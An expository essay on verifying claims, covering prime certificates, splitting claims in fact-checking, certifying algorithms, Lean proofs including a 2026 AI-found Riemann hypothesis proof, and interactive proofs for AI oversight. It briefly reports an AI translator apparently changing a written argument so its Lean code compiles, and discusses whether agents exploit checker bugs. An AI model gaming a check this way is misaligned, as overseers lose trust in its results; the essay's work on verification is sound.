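The logical form of a claim doesn't determine how long its certificate must be. "7 is prime" means that no number from 2 to 6 divides 7. A verifier can try all five, but for a prime of 300 digits the same method would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet Pratt (1975) showed in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* that primes of any size have short certificates.

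The certificate that 7 is prime uses the number 3. When the first six powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The sixth power is the first to leave a remainder of 1, so 3 has order 6 modulo 7. If 3 and 7 had a common factor greater than 1, that factor would divide every remainder, including 1, which is impossible. So no power of 3 shares such a factor with 7, and neither does any of the remainders. The remainders include every number from 1 to 6, so no number from 2 to 6 divides 7.

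The verifier doesn't need to calculate all six powers. Once she knows that 3⁶ leaves 1, the order of 3 must divide 6. If it were smaller than 6, then 3² or 3³ would leave 1 as well. They leave 2 and 6, so the order is 6. For any odd prime p, the certificate is a number x and the prime factors q of p − 1, and the verifier checks that

xᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and x^((p−1)/q) does not, for each q.

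She also has to check that each q is prime, so the certificate includes a smaller certificate for each of them, and so on down to 2. Skipping this step would make the check unsound. Suppose a cheat claims that 85, which is 5 × 17, is prime. He offers x = 4 and presents 6 × 14 as the prime factorization of 84. The 84th power of 4 leaves 1 when divided by 85, as required. Dividing 84 by 6 and by 14 gives the exponents 14 and 6, and both of those powers of 4 leave 16 rather than 1, so the remaining tests pass too.

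Pratt proved that the whole certificate needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines, and *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) later formalized this result in a proof assistant. For a 300-digit prime that is fewer than 4,000 lines, which a computer can check quickly. Producing the certificate may still be hard, because the prover has to factor p − 1.

A certificate that a number is prime works because one positive fact rules out every possible divisor. An everyday fact can also rule out a claim, but only if the two can't both be true. The FEVER dataset includes the claim "Shakira is Canadian", and a Wikipedia sentence calls her a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to treat this as a refutation, because a person can hold two citizenships. A record of her birth in Colombia would refute "Shakira was born in Canada", because nobody is born in two countries.

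A complete public register can certify a denial even when no single fact rules out the thing denied. In a country where a mortgage takes effect only once it is on the land register, one search can show that a house has no mortgage. The verifier trusts that the register is up to date and that she searched for the right property. Her search certifies the denial because registration is compulsory. A much larger database without such a rule would not be enough, because a mortgage could exist without being listed.

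Kekatos and colleagues warn that automated fact-checkers routinely treat a lack of proof for a claim as proof that the claim is false. Some look for the claim in a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts, and take a missing connection as a sign that it is false. Kekatos and colleagues propose limiting a guarantee of absence to a declared set of sources up to a stated date, and showing that the system considered every qualifying document in that set. The tenant's forty-page lease was such a set. They consider complete coverage impossible to establish for the open web.

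Outside such sets, short evidence generally can't certify absences, aggregates, statistics or forecasts. "Nobody has replicated this study" depends on every laboratory that might have tried. A total changes if one item is missing, so confirming each listed item doesn't confirm the total. A survey statistic depends on how the researchers chose their sample and on the people who didn't answer. Evidence can certify what a forecaster predicted and how earlier predictions turned out, but not what will happen. Agreed records can make some of these claims easier to check. Kekatos and colleagues cite VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Its verdicts depend on the accuracy of the filings, and a prover who knew the system might find errors that the 600 test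 claims didn't cover.

### The arithmetic of splitting a claim

A sentence in a report may make several claims, which a verifier can check separately. Suppose a sentence makes k claims and the verifier accepts it only if every claim passes. Let δ be the soundness error for a single claim, and β the chance that she rejects a true one.

If the whole claim is false, at least one part is false. The verifier accepts the claim only if that part passes, which happens with probability at most δ. So the soundness error of the whole claim is also at most δ, however many parts it has, even if her mistakes on different parts are related.

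Wrongful rejections add up, because the verifier rejects a true claim if she wrongly rejects any one of its parts. If she wrongly rejects each part with probability β, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she rejects a true claim with k parts is 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. When β is 2 percent, she rejects a true claim with 20 parts 33 percent of the time, and one with 100 parts 87 percent of the time. To keep the figure for 20 parts below 5 percent, she would have to reject no more than about one true part in 390.

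She can reduce these rejections by taking a second look at each part that fails. If the second look is independent and either pass is enough, the chance of rejecting a claim with 20 true parts falls from 33 percent to about 0.8 percent. This also raises the soundness error, because a false part now gets two chances. If δ was 5 percent, it rises to nearly 10 percent. The error rises much more if a prover can keep submitting new evidence for a false claim. With δ at 5 percent and independent errors, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64 percent of the time.

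The favorable result for soundness also assumes that she checks every part with the same care. If she has ten minutes for 20 parts, she can spend 30 seconds on each, and δ is likely to be much higher after 30 seconds than after ten minutes. If she runs out of time and accepts the remaining parts unread, any false part among them is certain to pass.

### When the parts do not add up to the claim

Splitting a claim into parts protects the verifier only if the truth of all the parts guarantees the truth of the claim. Otherwise, she can check every part correctly and still accept a false claim. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers take this to mean that the fight came first and probably that it contributed to the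 decision. If John had decided to leave before the fight, both parts are true but the sentence misleads.

Research agents make a similar mistake when they combine findings. In one report that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, the agent claimed that using three techniques together would keep very large AI models from becoming slow. Each technique can improve efficiency in some settings, but each can also add delays. None of the evidence tested all three together, so a checker who confirmed the techniques one by one would have missed the problem.

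The verifier therefore has to check the split too. It can do part of this without opening any source, by asking whether the claim could still be false if every part were true. For John and Marilyn it could, so the list needs another part about the order of events. Ordinary language does not yet have a more formal test. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion in the works they surveyed for when a split preserves the truth of a claim. If the prover splits the claim, it can also leave out the weakest part, so the verifier should compare the list with the original sentence.

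Parts can also lose the context that gave them their meaning. "David Beckham was with United" is clear on a page about Beckham, but on its own it could refer to several football clubs or an airline. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a language model tries to restore the context after each sentence is split. It replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, and adds the original's unstated assumptions. A wrong guess at any of these steps would produce a claim that nobody made. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a separate checklist that a model uses to test whether the parts stand alone and preserve the original relationship. Its splitting procedure can also stop and return "Cannot be decontextualized", which is better than making up the missing context.

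Chan and colleagues suggest also checking what readers will infer from a claim. A language model would list the likely inferences, and the system would lower the claim's score for each one that the evidence doesn't support. For John and Marilyn, the list would include the order of events. This could catch sentences that are true but misleading, though they acknowledge that the model might list irrelevant inferences. Checking inferences also gives a true claim more chances to fail, which may be why they propose a graded score rather than requiring every inference to be supported.

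### Whether splitting helps in experiments

The arithmetic doesn't show that splitting works in practice, and experimental results are mixed. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) uses 399 complicated rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. A language model split the rumors into 1,169 parts, and the team checked the split by hand. Three doctoral students labeled the parts true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified each label. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each rumor as a whole was true or false. The score in the table is macro F1, which gives equal weight to true and false rumors and equals 1 for perfect judgments.

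| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Parts with correct labels, each followed by all the evidence | 0.59 |
| Parts with correct labels, each followed by its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Parts without labels, each followed by its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each followed by its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each followed by all the evidence | 0.43 |

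Splitting a claim clearly helped only when each part came with its own evidence and a correct label. The difference between 0.56 and 0.59 could be due to chance. When the model supplied the labels, repeating all the evidence after every part made the results considerably worse. On MMM-Fact, another fact-checking dataset, splitting without labels or matched evidence lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

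Correct labels helped less than one would expect, since they should have settled most of the verdicts if the parts had captured each rumor fully. Either splitting the rumors lost something, or the language model that combined the parts used the labels badly. Akhter and colleagues did not test a fixed rule for combining the parts, such as accepting a rumor only if every part is true, so their results are better evidence about how models use lists of parts than about such a rule.

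Another of their measurements bears directly on soundness: Qwen3-14B labeled only 31 percent of the false parts as false. This figure is rough because the test set contained only about 20 false parts. Average accuracy can hide such failures because true parts are far more common, so a checker can score well by approving them while missing most of the false ones. A strict verifier would also reject any part that the model marked "unverified", which protects soundness but wrongly rejects more true parts.

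Splitting a claim can also direct attention to the wrong things. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested splitting on numerical claims by turning each one into yes-or-no questions. Performance fell, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the fact it was supposed to check.

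## Certificates checked by machine, and what is left for the human

Someone who checks a claim with hundreds of parts is likely to misjudge at least one. A computer program that applies a fixed rule can check a certificate with millions of parts. A person who relies on the program's result doesn't have to read the evidence, but must trust the program and know what the result means.

### Programs that justify their answers

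In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, added a program that tests whether a graph is planar. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and it is planar if it can be drawn without lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. Mehlhorn and Näher, who led the project, needed several days to find the bug, as Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues recount in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (2011). They concluded that a program should prove its answers in a way that the user can easily check.

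Computer scientists call such a program a certifying algorithm. It returns an answer along with a witness, and a separate checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves it is right for the given input. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) use the example of deciding whether a graph's points can be colored red and green so that every line joins two different colors. If they can, the coloring is the witness. If not, the witness is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colors have to alternate around a loop, so in a loop of five points the first and fifth would be the same color, even though a line joins them. The checker only has to confirm that the five lines are in the graph and form a loop, even if the graph has a million other points.

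The algorithm finds its witness by coloring one point red, its neighbors green, their neighbors red and so on, recording where each point got its color. If a line joins two points of the same color, the algorithm follows the records back from both ends until the two paths meet, which gives an odd cycle. The user doesn't need to know this, or the harder half of the theorem, that every graph without a two-coloring contains an odd cycle. That half gives completeness, which is the designer's concern. Soundness requires only that an odd cycle rules out a two-coloring.

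McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory course. But nobody knows an easy witness that a graph has no round trip visiting every point exactly once, as *GraphTrials* (2024) notes.

A checker is also a program and may have bugs. One of the researchers behind *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) used to answer this objection by saying that checkers are so simple that "one may assume that their implementations are correct". Then his team found that a published LEDA checker lacked a necessary step. It was meant to confirm that a list of pairs was as long as possible without using anyone twice, as when a dating service arranges one evening's dates. Suppose Ann could meet Ben or Cal, and Cal could also meet Dee. Every possible date involves Ann or Cal, so there can be at most two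 dates, and the names Ann and Cal are the witness. A correct answer is Ann with Ben and Cal with Dee. The published checker compared the number of dates with the limit but didn't confirm that each person had only one, so it would also have accepted Ann with Ben and Ann with Cal. Alkassar and colleagues wrote a corrected checker and proved it correct with two verification tools, which then became part of the trusted base.

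In 1997, George Necula applied the same division of labor to software from untrusted sources, under the name proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may never read memory outside its own area. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer derives a logical formula from the program that, if true, guarantees the program is safe, and then checks that the proof establishes the formula. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer derives the formula from the altered version, and the old proof will pass only if that version is also safe. The proof certifies only that the program obeys the policy, so a payroll program that stays within its own memory may still calculate wages incorrectly.

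### A proof of 17 million lines

A proof assistant brings this kind of checking to mathematics in general. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A user writes both a statement and its proof in code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and this check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof.

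Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work to write. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean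 code. The code had about 17 million lines, which would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line.

Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file that contains no runnable code. The independent checker nanoda accepted the file in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. On November 21, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

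Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model found the proof. Anyone concerned about this connection can rerun the scripts Rubinstein published.

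On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, with six kernels accepting it. Making the proof more than 200 times shorter changes very little for somebody who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, because the theorems have identical statements and a computer reads the proof either way. The shorter version is more useful to mathematicians who want to understand the argument, which no checker explains. Rubinstein's draft guide to the original proof is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

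The machine's computing resources are limited too. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He describes this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

### What people still had to check

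A referee normally spends most of her time checking the argument. With a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could leave that to the kernel and spend their time on a short statement, a list of axioms and the reliability of the checkers.

The two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean is that, for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. A reader has to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4 and so on. She also has to know that the statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

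These two lines depend on a definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described both the definition and the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so the prover could not have chosen a convenient wording. Their project had also used the same body of definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed a serious error.

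Alpöge's code could still have proved a different statement under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers put the intended statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the 17 million lines was exactly that statement.

The axioms matter because a Lean author can add new ones. Anyone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for unfinished work. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) describes it as a universal proof because it closes any goal. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry". For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also uses.

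The checker itself can still be flawed. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it, but it was invalid. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel lacked a necessary check, and the old copy of nanoda had a different bug that its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

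In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against the usual advice to run a second checker. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel let through. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker does help, although these errors came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof somebody had put forward.

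Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, under the supervision of Joachim Breitner. This doesn't remove the need for trust. As de Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also contain a bug. To guard against that, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Sutherland first had to replace an older copy of con-leche that did not support one kind of definition used in the proof.

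In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. That is reassuring about current agents, but the checker has to be sound whatever the prover attempts.

### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Suppose an AI model writes a program that draws up the night rota for a hospital ward. The rota repeats every week, and the manager wants a guarantee that no nurse works two nights in a row. The model numbers the nights from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday and supplies a machine-checked proof of this statement:

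For every nurse n and every d from 1 to 6, n does not work both night d and night d + 1.

The proof is correct and uses no extra axioms. But the program puts Ines on Sunday and Monday, so she works two nights in a row every week. The statement compares night 6 with night 7, but it doesn't compare night 7 (Sunday) with night 1 (Monday) of the next week. Ten more checkers would also accept the proof, because the statement it proves is true. A rota with nobody on it would satisfy the statement too.

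The manager can catch such errors without reading the proof. She can write down a rota she knows is unacceptable, such as Ines's, and check whether the statement rules it out. She can also read the statement slowly and ask what each clause is for.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does something similar for the November proof by removing clauses and showing which zeros this lets in. Alpöge had also proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, and here the release used its own statements instead of Mathlib's. Two of them use a strict inequality to exclude zeros with real part 0, and would have been false with "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0". Making a statement too narrow would be a more dangerous mistake. For example, a statement that covered only zeros with real part greater than 1 would be easy to prove, because there are none.

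Misstatements that make a claim false do less harm, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false claim. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Since Lean's natural numbers include 0, setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its kernel won't accept a proof of it.

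A successful proof is some evidence that the formal statement is right. Buzzard relies on this for the classification of finite simple groups, whose traditional proof fills thousands of pages and which a system from the company Axiom has now proved in Lean. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions behind the statement, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This argument works well against errors that would make the theorem false, because a false statement should not be provable, but less well against errors that would make it easier to prove.

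The statement may also be correct but different from the one readers expect. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

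Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, and it can make the code compile by changing the argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a person from settling what one particular theorem means. But anyone who wants to rely on the written argument still has to check it separately.

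### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Most text from language models has no formal statement for a kernel to check. Two papers from 2026 look for parts of a model's work that do have one.

In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), a model writes an outline of a proof, labels each step as, for example, an induction or a case split, and marks the gaps. A small trusted kernel turns each step into exact formulas that still need proof. For a case split on a condition, it produces two formulas, one assuming the condition and one assuming its opposite. The kernel proves the formulas itself or sends them to an outside solver, and it accepts the solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate. When a step fails, the kernel reports which one and why, and the model rewrites only that step.

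ProofSketcher solved 92.2 percent of the olympiad-level exercises in miniF2F, compared with 88.9 percent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, it solved 44.6 percent, compared with 37.1 percent. These scores measure only how often the system finds a proof. If the model writes a poor outline, the user gets no proof rather than a false theorem. The risk to soundness comes mostly from the trusted parts. Kommuru and colleagues warn that the code that translates formulas for the outside solver is "a common source of subtle unsoundness". Somebody also has to supply the formal statement at the start.

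*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) deals with ordinary tasks, such as answering questions from documents. Koomullil certifies the calculations that a system performs on a model's outputs, but doesn't try to prove that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct. Lean can confirm, for instance, that the sources cover exactly 82.3 percent of an answer's claims by weight, but a model has decided which claims they cover. Koomullil declares each judgment of this kind as a named assumption, so a user can see it and decide whether to accept it. He lists five assumptions that will always remain, including whether two texts mean the same thing and whether a passage supports a claim.

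| What the proof certifies | What it takes for granted | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims make up no more than a set share of the answer | How a model split the answer, and whether it read each source correctly | Caught every planted contradiction, with 6.4% false blocks |
| Within a declared set of edits, rewording a text changes its numerical representation less than changing its meaning does | Which rewordings preserve the meaning | Condition held for 20–30% of short adversarial queries and 98–100% of long paragraphs |
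| An agent's action meets stated conditions | That the conditions cover every danger | Blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, with no false blocks |

The check for contradictions addresses a weakness of scores that count only support. In Koomullil's example, a medical assistant reports 95 percent support for a recommendation, but the drug's official label, which the system itself retrieved, contradicts its claim that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug. His system records evidence for and against each claim separately and withholds the answer if the contradicted share is too large. In the test, a simpler method based on text similarity also caught every planted contradiction at one setting, but its false-block rate at that setting was 26.6 percent. All six of Koomullil's hypotheses passed in the final round, but he had revised them in earlier rounds, so the result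 needs repeating on other data.

The test with agents ran in a controlled file system. The certificates did much better than a list of forbidden patterns, which blocked 28 percent of the unsafe actions, but they fell well short of Koomullil's target of 95 percent. The unsafe actions that got through had correct proofs, because they did satisfy every condition they were checked against, just as Ines's rota satisfied the statement about nights 1 to 7. The log of these actions could be used to identify the missing conditions only because Koomullil had planted the actions and knew they were unsafe.

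His contradiction check also depends on the documents the system retrieves. If they contain a falsehood and the model repeats it consistently, the answer can pass with a valid certificate.

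## Questioning a single prover

In every check so far, the prover has only handed over its evidence. A verifier can also ask the prover questions. If the prover can't predict the questions, the verifier can check some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, including many denials.

### Telling two graphs apart

Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. If they were the same, a renaming that turns one into the other would be a certificate of that. To show that they differ, the prover has to rule out every renaming, and graphs with 100 points have about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. As Shu and colleagues note, nobody knows a general certificate for this that is easy to check.

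Take two small graphs on the points 1 to 6. Graph A is one loop through all six points, and graph B is two separate triangles. Counting doesn't separate them, because both have six lines and two lines at every point. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the points of the chosen graph at random.
3. She sends the prover the renamed graph, with its lines in random order, and asks which graph it came from.

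If she sends the lines 1–4, 2–3, 4–6, 3–5, 6–1 and 5–2, the prover sees two triangles, 1-4-6 and 2-3-5, and answers B. She could see this too with only six points, but she may not know how to tell large graphs apart. She can still check the answer because she knows which graph she chose.

If the prover is lying, the two graphs are the same apart from the names. A random renaming of A then looks exactly like a random renaming of B, so the graph the verifier sends contains no information about the coin toss. However powerful the prover is, it can only guess, and it is right half the time. With a fresh coin toss and renaming each round, its chance of passing all 20 rounds is one in 1,048,576.

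An honest prover has to get all 20 answers right. A model that recognizes the graph 95 percent of the time would pass only about 36 percent of the time, so a verifier dealing with an unreliable prover might allow a few mistakes and ask more questions.

A blind tasting works the same way. Somebody who can't tell two wines apart can test a friend's claim that they taste different by pouring one in secret and asking which it is. The test is sound only if the taste is the friend's only clue. If one glass is chipped, he can use the chip to tell the glasses apart and pass even when both hold the same wine.

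*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar test for numbers. The prover claims that 2 is not a square modulo 15, meaning that no square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 15. The verifier squares a random number that shares no factor with 15, then tosses a coin to decide whether to double the result. The remainder is 1 or 4 if she left it alone and 2 or 8 if she doubled it, so a prover who can recognize squares knows how the coin fell. For a modulus of several hundred digits, recognizing squares is easy for somebody who knows its prime factors and apparently very hard for anyone else. The prover's advantage can therefore be knowledge of the factors rather than greater computing power.

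### Why the questions must be unpredictable

If the verifier always sent A, then B, then A again, a cheat could pass without looking at the graphs. *Quantum Proofs* (Vidick and Watrous, 2016) explains why this is a general problem. If a verifier uses no randomness, the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and send her the transcript to check by herself. The transcript is then an ordinary certificate, so the conversation doesn't let her verify anything more than a certificate would.

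The verifier doesn't always have to keep her random choice secret to ask an unpredictable question. In the graph test, the coin flip must stay secret because the prover's task is to name the result. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier announces her random numbers, but only after the prover has committed to the answer she will use them to test.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this protocol for checking very long sums. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes it as converting a claim about the sum of 2ᴺ values of a polynomial into a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point.

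Here is an example with two variables. Let

g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y.

The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. These values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the claim is true, but the verifier will check it without adding them up. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0, 102 as 1, and so on.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result as a polynomial in x: s₁(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x² + 4x + 3.
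2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
3. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Since s₁(5) = 48, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48.
4. The prover sends s₂(y) = g(5, y) = 28y + 10.
5. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 10 + 38 = 48.
6. She picks another random number, say 3, and finds that s₂(3) = 94. She then works out g(5, 3) = 75 + 10 + 9 = 94 herself and accepts.

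Suppose the prover had claimed 12. The true s₁ would fail the first check, so the prover sends x² + 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 9. At x = 5, this polynomial gives 53, while the true one gives 48. The prover then has to defend a second false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 53. It can send 33y + 10, which passes the next check because 10 + 43 = 53. But at y = 3 this gives 109, which is 8 modulo 101, while the verifier's own calculation gives 94.

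This cheat would have succeeded if she had picked 0 either time, because the false and true polynomials agree there. A cleverer cheat could do slightly better, but the chance of escaping detection is at most 3 in 101, because two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and two different straight lines at no more than one.

If the polynomials must have low degree, a prover who lies about one sum has to send a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, so one random point is enough to test it. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that the verifier has to check the degree of every polynomial she receives. Without a limit, the prover could send one of degree 100 that matches the true s₁ everywhere except at 0, where it gives 4 instead of 3. The sum would come to 12, and she would notice the difference only if she picked 0.

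The verifier also can't skip the last step, in which she calculates g(5, 3) herself. Wang points out that a prover could use a different polynomial from the start and answer every question about it consistently. Only her own calculation checks whether the answers match the polynomial she asked about.

The general bound on the soundness error is the number of variables times the total degree, divided by the size of the number system. For the example, this bound is 6/101, which is looser than the direct count. A larger prime reduces the error. Shu and colleagues use 2⁶¹ − 1 for sums with up to 400 variables, and the error stays below one in a quadrillion. A sum with 400 variables has 2⁴⁰⁰ terms, a 121-digit number, but the verifier needs only 400 rounds and one calculation of g.

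### What IP = PSPACE promises

To use sum-check on a logical formula, one first turns the formula into a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial equals 1 for each combination of values that makes the formula true and 0 for every other combination, so its sum over all combinations counts those that satisfy the formula. If the prover can show that this sum is 0, working modulo a prime larger than the number of combinations, it has shown that no combination satisfies the formula.

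This gives every claim in coNP an interactive proof. For example, a prover could convince Meta's employee that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another.

IP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can confirm a "yes" by questioning a prover, with a small chance of error. Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP equals PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. For any of these, a verifier with limited time can check a single prover's "yes" without assuming that the prover is honest or knowing how capable it is.

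The theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest prover can run efficiently. Wang explains that in the general version of sum-check, the prover's work doubles with each extra variable. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol that applies sum-check to a computation one layer at a time. This keeps the prover's work polynomial, and the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers. Protocols that are practical for both sides in this sense are called doubly efficient.

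### When the computation includes a human judgment

These protocols need the whole computation in a form that can be turned into a polynomial. That is a serious obstacle for AI oversight, where the right answer often depends on what a person would think.

Suppose g(x, y) records whether a lawyer finds a contract acceptable, where x is 1 if the contract has an indemnity clause and 0 if not, and y does the same for an arbitration clause. She can judge all four versions. But the last step of sum-check requires a value such as g(5, 3), which she can't judge because no contract has x = 5. The verifier could calculate a value for g(5, 3) from her four answers, but with 40 optional clauses, this would take about a trillion answers.

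Complexity theory treats the lawyer as an oracle because the verifier sees only her answers. A theorem relativizes if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize. If the oracle's answers are random, there are almost certainly questions that can be answered in polynomial memory but whose answers no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier.

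Irving and Marshall argue, in *The need to relativise in debate*, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can write a person down as a circuit, let alone extend that circuit to take the numbers between 2 and 100 as inputs. They call this a heuristic and concede that somebody may find an application that breaks it. It also applies only when the verifier is as messy as a human. A proof checker like Lean's is a written-out program, so techniques that don't relativize are available there. Relativizing is also not enough by itself, because a shared oracle can represent the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's.

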